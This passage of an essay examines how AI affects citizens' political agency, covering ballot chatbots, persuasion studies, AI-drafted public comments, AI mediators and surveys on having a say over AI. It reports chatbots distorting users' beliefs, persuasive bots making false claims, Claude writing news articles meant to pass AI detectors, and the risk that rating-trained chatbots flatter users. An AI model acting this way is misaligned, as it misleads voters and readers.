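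One practical test of whether an opinion is a person's own is whether they can explain and defend it without the chatbot. The second BallotBot survey was a mild version of this test. Explanations from the guide group averaged 4.96 out of 10, and those from the chatbot group averaged 0.17 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So one session with a chatbot did not detectably harm people's reasoning. Week-long experiments provide little evidence about whether ten years of asking a chatbot first would harm it.

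### What happens in real conversations

In experiments, researchers give people a political task and a chatbot they have carefully set up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at what people do on their own, using about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations, and the researchers saw only summaries.

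They were looking for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really hers, or with actions that don't fit her values. Their own example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest:

| What could go wrong | In the forest example |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | A chatbot leads her to think the forest is poor scrubland, when endangered species live there. |
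| Distorted value judgements | She knows what lives there, but comes under pressure to accept that economic needs should come first. |
| Distorted actions | She wants to protect the forest, but a chatbot drafts her public comment and it doesn't say what she thinks. |

Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Distorted beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%, or about one conversation in 1,300. These figures measure the potential for harm, since a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed clear signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it.

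Politics falls mostly under Sharma and colleagues' "Society & Culture" category. About 5% of conversations in that category had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% for software development. The bar for "moderate" is fairly low. Under the rating instructions, a chatbot reaches it by agreeing, for instance, that American police shoot thousands of unarmed people from ethnic minorities every year. A vague remark that suspicions about the 2020 election "raise questions" counts only as mild.

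Some of the patterns were political. In one group of severe cases, users asked for moral verdicts on public figures, institutions, neighbours and business rivals. The chatbot answered with words such as "pathetic" and "monsters", and the users accepted them. In about 50 milder cases, users had Claude write entire news articles, mostly on political or military subjects, and asked for text that would get past AI detectors. Sharma and colleagues classify this as handing over one's own actions, but the greatest risk was surely to the readers' judgement.

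The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. This result comes from a different sample, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues can't tell why the share rose. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have rated fewer conversations to complain about them, so other conversations would make up a larger share of the sample.

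Users rated the potentially harmful conversations more favorably than average. Their ratings fell below average when they regretted acting on the chatbot's advice, but stayed above it when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make people feel better informed while leaving them less informed. BallotBot reduced overconfidence, but its designers had tied it to an official document and were not trying to please anyone.

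The classification is imprecise. When a person checked a sample of the ratings, the AI model's severity level matched theirs exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. Users of other chatbots may also behave differently.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard every loss of skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. By the same reasoning, a voter who can no longer find her way through a 144-page guide has lost little if a chatbot explains it properly. The comparison is helpful, but it fails when the tool is wrong. A driver finds out about a mistake when she arrives at the wrong house, but a voter with a false idea of what a law does may never find out, because her single vote changes nothing she can see and the law may take years to have any effect. Voters therefore need to keep enough skill to check a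 chatbot's explanations.

### Persuasion and loss of agency

Chatbots can also be used to try to sway voters. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then had them chat for about six minutes with a bot that supported one of the two. Gizmodo's *Chatbots Show Promise in Swaying Voters, Researchers Find* reports a sample of 2,306. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris bot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot moved a little over two points towards him, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift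 Our Political Beliefs?* The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where people who had opposed the bot's candidate moved about 10 points.

A shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale will almost certainly vote the same way, and only people near the middle might switch. Campaigns would also have to persuade people to spend six minutes with their bot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate study that estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, though the traditional methods were still easier to use on a large scale.

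In a much bigger study published in *Science* the same month, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The set-up they tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. But the techniques that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate, and about 30% of the claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate.

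Hackenburg also helped lead the British experiments in which a persuasive chatbot had no more effect than an ordinary one. Those results conflict less than they seem to with the *Nature* and *Science* studies, in which the AI was there to argue for a candidate or a position. In the British experiments, people were researching factual claims with their own questions, and the persuasive chatbot was compared with another chatbot that also informed them.

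A voter who changes her mind after such a conversation can still be in control of her vote. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* describes autonomy as self-government, in which people develop their own sense of value, decide what matters most to them and act accordingly. Changing one's mind for a good reason is part of that. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* explains that Lin's bots had instructions to be positive, respectful and focused on facts. If a Trump supporter learns from one of them that a Harris policy would help her disabled son, and she thinks better of Harris for it, she has used her own values to judge new information. She could have dismissed the claim, and she can still discuss it with her husband, who may dispute it, and change her mind back if it turns out to be wrong.

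It would be different if she accepted the chatbot's conclusion without a reason she could examine, or got into the habit of asking it what to think. Then she could tell her husband only that the chatbot said so. The chatbot's supplier could change her vote by changing the model, even if she had never been persuaded of anything.

False claims complicate this distinction. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers on the *Nature* study, told XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* that some of what the bots presented as fact was wrong, and that in all three countries the bots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims. Suppose the policy for disabled children doesn't exist. The mother has reasoned just as well as before, and the two conversations feel the same to her, but her vote won't achieve what she wants. However carefully she weighs the bot's arguments, she can't discover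 this without checking another source. She may also feel more competent after the conversation, so her internal efficacy would rise even though her influence over the result had fallen.

A bot that makes only true claims but picks the ones that favor its candidate is a milder problem. Voters hear one-sided arguments all the time, and can allow for the bias as long as they know which side the arguments come from.

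### Two tenants and a ballot measure

In November 2024, Californians voted on Proposition 33, one of the three measures in the BallotBot experiment. It would have repealed a state law limiting rent control, so that cities and counties could also cap rents on single-family homes and newly built housing. Two hypothetical tenants, Rosa and Dan, rent similar flats in the same city. Each has ten minutes to fill in a ballot and can use a chatbot.

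Rosa asks the chatbot what the measure would change. She learns that it wouldn't lower her rent by itself, because her city would first have to pass its own rule. She asks why opponents are worried, and reads that builders might put up fewer homes. Now she has to weigh cheaper rent for people who already have a flat against the risk that flats become harder to find for everyone else. The chatbot can tell her what economists have found about the size of each effect, but not how much she should care about each group. She thinks of her brother, who has been looking for a place since spring, and votes no.

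Dan asks a chatbot how he should vote on rent control. It recommends a yes because, as a tenant, he would probably benefit. This assumes that Dan wants to vote for whatever is best for his own rent, which he never said. Perhaps he does, but he may also care how rent control would affect his brother, whom they didn't discuss.

Taking a shortcut doesn't necessarily mean that Dan has given up his judgement. In a study of five insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot, the political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the details, but knew which measures the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed voters. The shortcut worked because voters knew what the insurers wanted. Dan, however, doesn't know what his chatbot's recommendation is based on, and it might have been different if he had mentioned that he hopes to buy a house.

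He could fix most of this with one more message, telling the chatbot what he cared about and asking which vote fitted best and what the strongest objection was. He would then be using it as a voting advice application. The German chatbot worked similarly, asking people for their opinions on up to ten policies before ranking the parties for them.

Many chatbots would let Dan do any of these things. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which people had to decide on proposals such as extending Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to all Americans. They could ask a chatbot to explain the proposal, list the pros and cons, debate it with them or help in any other way. In the Collective Intelligence Project's global survey, far more people wanted AI to explain a community decision than to make it. But they might answer differently if they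 had to finish a ballot with nine other measures on it that night. A designer who wanted to help Dan could have the chatbot ask what matters to him before it recommends anything, which would take perhaps half a minute.

That evening, both tenants might tell a pollster that they felt well informed. The pollster could learn more by asking each tenant to give the best argument against their own vote without using a phone.

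## Does AI help citizens be heard by those in power?

Between elections, a tenant can write to her council, comment on a draft regulation, answer a consultation or sit in a residents' assembly. AI makes all of this easier, because a chatbot can turn a complaint about a landlord into a polite letter that cites the housing code. It also helps people who barely care about the issue and firms paid to fake public anger. Whether the tenant gains any influence depends on how officials respond to a much larger number of letters and comments.

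### What a letter tells a councillor

A councillor who receives 300 letters against a plan learns that 300 people dislike it, and that each disliked it enough to spend an evening writing. Knowing how strongly people object is often more useful than knowing how many do, because nearly every decision slightly annoys a lot of people.

Suppose a council is considering closing a library and moving a bus stop. A letter takes an hour to write unaided and two minutes with a chatbot. Residents write if they care enough about a decision to spend the time a letter takes.

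| Plan | Would give up an hour | Would give up only two minutes | Letters without AI | Letters with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the library | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |
| Move the bus stop | 50 | 1,250 | 50 | 1,300 |

Without AI, the councillor gets six times as many letters about the library as about the bus stop, so she can see where the serious opposition is. With AI, she gets 1,300 letters about each. She hears from everyone who minds at all, but she can't pick out the 300 people who would really miss the library.

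Probability gives another way to see the loss. Say she starts out thinking that strong and weak opposition to a plan are equally likely. Before AI, 300 letters arrive in 80% of cases of strong opposition and in 10% of cases of weak opposition. When they arrive, the chance that opposition is strong is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

Now let cheap drafting raise those two figures to 90% and 60%. The same 300 letters give

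0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

which is not far above the 50% she started with. A sensible councillor would pay less attention to the pile, and residents who wrote by hand would lose influence along with everyone else. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever cheap writing swells the pile proportionally more in the weak cases than in the strong ones.

Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, makes the same argument in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. He says public engagement assumes "some friction, some effort", and that if AI removes that effort, officials can't tell what matters to people.

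Even before chatbots, though, the effort people put into a letter wasn't a fair measure of how much they cared. A retired solicitor can write a good letter in twenty minutes, while a hospital cleaner who left school at 15 may need a whole evening, which she may not have. If she stays silent, the councillor wrongly concludes that she doesn't mind losing the library. A chatbot can help people like her write, which gives the councillor a more accurate count of who objects.

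### Better comments from everyone

The number of messages matters most when officials treat them as a rough vote. When American federal agencies draft regulations, they are supposed to weigh the content of public comments instead. Anyone may comment, and the agency must respond to significant arguments and evidence, so one good comment can in principle outweigh thousands of copies of a bad one. Well-resourced groups with specialist knowledge have long dominated this process.

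In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested whether AI could help people take part. They asked two groups to write mock comments on a policy proposal, one with help from a language model and one without. At every level of education, participants found the writing easier with AI, and reviewers rated the AI-assisted comments higher.

The model did not help less-educated people more than others, so the gap between them stayed roughly the same. It could still change whose comments officials take seriously. Suppose a comment needs at least six marks out of ten to be taken seriously. If a graduate's comment improves from 6.5 to 7.5 and a school-leaver's from 5.5 to 6.5, the gap is still one mark, but the school-leaver's comment now passes. Arsenault and Kreps make this case for AI as a way to include people whom the process has neglected. It depends on officials keeping the same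 threshold. If every comment is well written, they may start looking for something else, such as original data or a known organisation's letterhead.

AI did not improve participants' self-rated understanding of the policy. Education remained the strongest predictor of that understanding, as Arsenault and Kreps note in a summary of the work. A participant could therefore submit an argument she would struggle to defend if an official asked her about it. Because no agency received the comments, the experiment can't show whether better writing changes a regulation.

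In a 2020 field experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 advocacy emails to roughly 7,200 American state legislators. Humans wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. On three of the six issues, reply rates did not clearly differ between the two kinds. On the other three, legislators replied to the AI's emails less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. Legislators' offices evidently took most of the AI's emails for constituents' own. However, a reply does not show that a legislator would change their vote, and in 2020 few offices had any reason to suspect that AI had written an email.

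### Twenty thousand emails about heaters

On 6 June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles voted seven to five to reject rules meant to shift households from gas heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance they sold. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

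*AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a *Los Angeles Times* investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas utility.

The agency's staff already had suspicions. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on the emails. Of the five who replied, two had sent their message and three knew nothing about it. So some of the emails were false, but five replies are too few to estimate the share with any precision. Even if the five were a random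 sample, which is doubtful, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of them, so the headline in Government Technology overstates the evidence. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company did not use its AI tools in this campaign, and the agency never established that it had. A program can put 20,000 names on variations of a template without AI.

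The emails may have decided the vote, but nobody has shown that they did. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched sides. Klink thinks the emails made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said so in a sponsored article promoting his campaign. Unnamed agency insiders also thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The board was under plenty of other pressure, though. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members who wanted to look at milder options cited cost and the strain on the power grid.

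In a similar campaign around San Francisco, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 emails against a rule phasing out gas water heaters, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Staff at the regional air agency later recommended delaying the rule by a year. At least ten of the people named on emails in the campaign had not agreed to send them, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by Sierra Club, which itself campaigns for such rules. One intern could write 85 emails in a few days, so AI was hardly essential. If the emails had any effect, it was because officials believed that residents had sent them.

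In both places, real residents also opposed the rules, and they could lose from the scandal too. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that more AI comments make "all comments in general" less credible, and that tighter checks will put people off commenting. Officials may now give less weight to a sincere email from a homeowner worried about the price of a new heater.

### Putting the effort back

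California responded with a law, SB 1159, which Cabaldon wrote. It passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor signed it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Under the bill's main provision, an AI system does not count as a "person" or "member of the public" in the state's laws on public meetings and records.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), acknowledges that no agency was treating AI as a person, so the effect of this is uncertain. The committee therefore proposed two additions. One would let people use AI for their own messages, as long as they sent roughly as many as an ordinary person would. The other would ban knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person had contacted the government.

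The second addition more closely matches what happened to the people whose names appeared on emails they had never seen. But if Clevinger is right that CiviClick used no AI, a ban on faking messages with AI would not have applied to the case that helped inspire the bill. To apply, the ban would have to cover messages faked by any method.

Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that an official could dismiss an inconvenient critic as a machine, and that checking who is human would mean questioning people who have a right to comment under an alias. An alias could protect, for example, a nurse who wants to criticise the county hospital that employs her.

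Ireland has tried a simpler remedy. The Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals over failed requests for environmental records. Staff had complained that AI-written appeals were so long that they risked missing the point. In April 2026 the office stopped taking appeals by email and now accepts them only by post or through a web form with a word limit (TheStory.ie, *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email*, 2026). One official observed that people could still paste AI text into the form, and another worried about people who find websites difficult.

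This is a clearer example of AI-written submissions changing a public decision than either Californian case, although the decision only concerned how people may appeal. The office had seen no sign of automated appeals, and a €50 fee for each appeal makes a flood of them unlikely. Fees do restore a signal of how much people care, but €50 means much less to a property developer than to a pensioner. A word limit saves the reader time and takes the writer little effort. Confirming each message by email would catch some of those sent in other people's names, but it wouldn't show how strongly people hold their opinions.

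Some people send more messages because AI makes it manageable for them. Hannah and Paul George, a couple in Kent, England, estimated they had spent hundreds of hours trying to oppose a planning application near their home. They then built Objector, a service that searches applications for grounds to object and drafts the letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites it as an example of AI overwhelming government. The service may give residents without hundreds of hours to spare their first realistic chance to object, but it may also make a family wait another year for one of the new homes.

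### Who reads the pile?

American federal agencies increasingly use language models to process public comments, according to *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026). If a resident uses a chatbot to expand a one-line complaint into a page, the agency's software may shorten it to one line again.

AI could help citizens be heard. The 2023 Schneier on Security essay *AI Could Shore Up Democracy* proposed using AI to group similar comments and pick out the ones that fit no group. Officials who can't find the distinctive comments will choose whom to hear in other ways, such as by who gave most to the campaign. The number of comments matters less if software can find the one that describes a real flaw in a draft.

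The working paper *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that AI summaries of large consultations can under-represent minority views, and that the order in which the model receives the comments can bias the summary. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a new tram line. Most write about fares and noise, but 100 wheelchair users point out that the platforms are too low. A summary of the main themes could describe 99% of the comments accurately but omit the platforms, so officials who rely on it might not fix them.

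### An AI at the door

In theory, campaigns also listen to voters when canvassers hear at the door what people are angry about. An AI can now hold that conversation. Experiments on chatbot persuasion measure whether such conversations change minds, but people may also object to being canvassed by an AI at all.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about an opposing campaign that wanted to talk to them about it. The description randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. The table shows how each change affected answers on seven-point scales.

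| What people judged | Chatbot instead of human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| The outreach is acceptable | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| It would do some good | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| I would avoid such campaigns in future | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
| I think worse of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
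| I would take part | No clear difference | No clear difference / −0.23 |

People disliked the chatbot about as much as they disliked an open attempt to change their minds. They apparently felt pressured by the persuasion, but thought it improper for a campaign to use a machine for something a person ought to do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that the two objections would reinforce each other, but found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, using a chatbot did less extra damage on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade people.

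People were just as willing to talk to the chatbot as to the human, and the results are precise enough to rule out a drop in willingness of more than about 0.2 points. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot. A voter who never answers the door to a canvasser might type her complaint into a chat window, but the campaign would hear it only if somebody there read the transcripts, which the experiment did not test. Participants also only imagined the conversation, after spending about twenty seconds on the page that described it.

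### AI in the citizens' assembly

In deliberation, a group of citizens discusses an issue at length and tries to reach a considered view, often to advise a government. This is expensive because it needs people to recruit members, keep order, check facts and write up the result. AI could do much of this work, but an earlier study by the same two researchers suggests that using AI might put people off.

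In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans six tasks involved in deliberation, and randomly assigned three to AI and three to humans. Interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower for the AI tasks, about 15% of a standard deviation, and ratings of the quality of the discussion were 0.29 points lower. Those ratings combined responses to five statements. One of them, that the arrangement makes it hard for "people like me to get their voices heard", is close to external efficacy, but the published result doesn't show how much of the drop came from that statement.

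People were especially wary of letting AI summarise contributions and combine opinions, the tasks for which many researchers consider it most promising. They minded it much less as a fact-checker. This makes some sense if they want other people to hear them out in an assembly, because a machine can check facts without anyone feeling ignored.

AI may have reduced interest in deliberation but not in talks with a campaign because people expect more human attention from an assembly than from a political opponent. The difference may also be partly due to study design, since each German saw AI and human versions side by side, while the Americans and Britons read about only one. The drop was small on average, and it disappeared among people who think AI is good for society. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that this would create a new divide in which AI's critics stay at home. An assembly advising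 on AI policy would then lose many of the members it most needs to hear from.

### Finding common ground

People who actually use an AI mediator seem to like it more. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known test in *Science* in 2024, with 5,734 participants in Britain. Members of small groups privately wrote their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted several statements meant to capture the group's view, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

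Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer and less biased. Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The successful statements included dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position. Tessler's team then found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population.

This built on an earlier experiment in which people also preferred AI-written group statements to human ones. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, describes that experiment and other ways AI may widen a discussion. In one study, an AI suggested politer wordings to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the quality of the conversation improved. In another, adding language models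 to mixed groups of Afghans discussing politics broadened the range of ideas that women contributed.

These results conflict with the German reluctance less than they might seem to. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents only read about AI, while Tessler's participants used it, and experience may make people more willing to take part. But people deciding whether to spend a weekend at an assembly usually have only a description of the AI. Including a five-minute trial of the AI mediator in a random half of the invitations would show whether experience overcomes the reluctance.

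None of this mediation changed a public decision, because no government had agreed to act on the statements. Landlords and tenants can endorse a paragraph about "fair and predictable rents", and the landlords can still raise the rent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the hope of replacing the mess of politics and power with something more reasonable. That criticism applies to AI mediators if a council treats their statement as the end of the matter. Many people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey felt held back by the belief that their view would change nothing, and a better summary won't help them. A council could do more by promising in advance to answer each recommendation and by publishing a list of the clauses it changed as a result.

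### From collecting opinions to winning seats

Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer and science fiction writer, used AI to consult voters when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. An AI avatar answered thousands of voters' questions, and software sorted online comments into themes so that his team could see what people cared about. Anyone could propose edits to his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared files, and the team adopted some of them. Citizens did influence his campaign's decisions, but he came fifth of 56 candidates, with about 155,000 votes, and so did not gain the power to carry out their proposals as governor.

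Anno then founded Team Mirai, which won one seat in the upper house of parliament in 2025 and 11 in the lower house in 2026. Some voters may simply have liked a young outsider who could explain technology, or his policies on tax and social insurance, so the party's success doesn't prove that voters wanted AI to collect their opinions. Still, the party now has members of parliament who might use the ideas people send it. By contrast, most of the AI candidates and parties that Malý and colleagues examined have little organisation behind the chatbot. The researchers describe participation in such projects as turning citizens into inputs for an algorithm, and ask how much political weight those inputs carry.

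Whether AI helps Team Mirai get citizens heard by those in power depends partly on seat numbers. In October 2026 three larger parties reached a working-level agreement to cut 31 of the 176 lower house seats that parties win in proportion to their votes. Anno opposed the cut because it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to break through, according to J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026). He welcomed another part of the deal, a new formula meant to bring each party's seats closer to its share of the vote. The larger parties submitted their bill about two weeks later, as *Japan's Ruling Parties, DPFP Submit Lower House Seat Cut Bill* (2026) reports. With 11 of 465 members, Team Mirai could object but had far too few votes to stop them.

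## Do people feel they have a say over AI itself?

How fast companies develop AI, which jobs they give it and where they build its data centres will affect nearly everyone. These are collective decisions, like a rent cap or a rule about gas heaters, but voters have rarely had a direct say in them. Companies make many of them in private, and governments choose how far to intervene. A woman could be happy with the AI in her tax office and get good advice from her chatbot, yet still feel that other people are imposing AI on her.

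### Four in five Americans

In May 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults how much say they felt they had in how AI "is developed and regulated by companies and government". According to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 48.7% answered "not at all" and 29.7% "not much", so 78.4% felt they had little or no say. Another 14.4% answered "somewhat" and 7.1% "very much".

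The figure is high, but we can't tell from it whether AI is unusual, because the survey didn't ask the same question about another technology. Perhaps four in five Americans would also say they have little influence over new medicines, nuclear power or social media. In the OECD's survey, only 31% of people felt they had a say in government decisions of any kind, so 21.5% for AI is not obviously unusual. The question also combined companies and government, so someone who thinks their senator would listen to them but OpenAI would not has no good way to answer it.

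A better survey would ask each person about one randomly assigned technology, with separate questions about companies and government. If, for example, 78% felt shut out of decisions about AI but only 55% felt shut out of decisions about medicines, researchers would need an explanation specific to AI.

Stone reports in *The UK AI Compass* (2026) that 80% of 2,911 British adults surveyed in December 2025 did not trust their government to be able to control AI, although 85% wanted stronger laws to make it safe. Respondents may doubt the government's competence more than its willingness to listen. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* is more relevant to external efficacy, because it describes a fear among Britons that ministers will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

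Other surveys concern people's control over AI in their own lives. In a Pew survey, 57% of Americans believed they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61% wanted more control, according to The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives*. Semafor's *Trust in AI higher for China, Brazil residents than for Americans* reports that 79% of Chinese respondents and 59% of Americans surveyed by the public relations firm Edelman felt that generative AI was "forced" on them. Yet the Chinese respondents were much more open to using it. People can evidently feel pushed into a technology and still like it, so whether they feel they have a choice is a poor measure of whether they oppose it.

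In a British survey, 52% thought the public should be consulted before AI enters public services, while only one in five would leave the decision to experts (Think Digital Partners, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, 2025). Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that American voters of both parties said the public should decide AI's future, not Silicon Valley billionaires. The wording of that question favoured the public, and the poll was for an organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The same 1,502 voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so many people seem to want a say over AI, but not enough to change their vote.

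There is also some evidence on how much influence people actually have, not just how much they feel they have. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public about AI, and states in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening". It notes that officials who struggle to understand AI tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed it or invested in it. People who tell Verasight they have little say may therefore be right.

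### Expecting AI to take jobs

Some people may lose faith in democracy because of how they expect AI to affect jobs. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaces more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, which includes discussing it and taking part in shaping policy. Both links remained after the researchers adjusted for political views, attitudes to technology and social background.

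The average European in the survey was only slightly pessimistic, scoring 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. But the survey took place in April and May 2021, as Tognetti (2026) notes in *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*, well before ChatGPT was released. Opinion now looks more pessimistic. In most of the nine Western countries covered by YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, majorities expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In Stone's survey, 74% of British adults expected fewer jobs and 10% expected more.

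The European data can't establish that fear of job losses damages people's view of democracy. The influence could run the other way, because someone who has already given up on politicians may expect them to let companies replace workers. Losing a job could also make someone gloomy about both AI and parliament, without either view causing the other.

Granulo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Both samples were nationally representative, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned each participant to read about a future in which AI eliminates more jobs than it creates or one in which it creates more than it eliminates. In both countries, people who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically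 with future AI developments.

Readers were randomly assigned a version, so the text caused these differences, not pessimism they already had. But with only two versions, we can't tell whether the bad news lowered trust or the good news raised it. A third group that read nothing about jobs would have settled this.

ScienceBlog describes the effect as "very large", a label researchers usually keep for differences of more than a full standard deviation. In the British experiment on AI in government, reading only about AI's benefits increased people's sense of lost control by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It would be surprising if a short text had a so much larger effect on people's real trust in their institutions. More likely, many participants reported how they would feel if the future they had just read about came true. Their answers are still useful, but people are not very good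 at predicting their own reactions.

The experiments also did not isolate political efficacy. Someone may be less willing to engage because she thinks nothing she does will matter, or because she finds the subject depressing and would rather avoid it. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. Asking participants whether people like them could affect how employers use AI would have been an easy first step.

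### Does worry make people act?

A similar experiment suggests the opposite about engagement. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some participants read one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician, while a control group read none. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real petitions on Change.org.

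In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed these answers as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear effect |

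Bad news made people more likely to want the government to act, but it did not change how likely they were to act themselves. The results of Granulo and colleagues might suggest that bad news would discourage people from acting. In this experiment, the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, mainly those who had no firm opinion on AI and jobs beforehand.

The promises may explain the difference. Everyone who read bad news from Battiston's politician also read that somebody intended to act on it, which could have kept readers from feeling the situation was hopeless. The optimistic and balanced statements may have reassured people that a petition was unnecessary. The outcomes differ too, since signing a petition takes a minute, while "engaging with future AI developments" could mean years of meetings. An experiment that varied the bad news and the promise separately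 would show whether the promise matters.

Stated willingness also overstates how many people act. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of the gap may be because the polling company made the researchers put the petition link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on what people said they would do.

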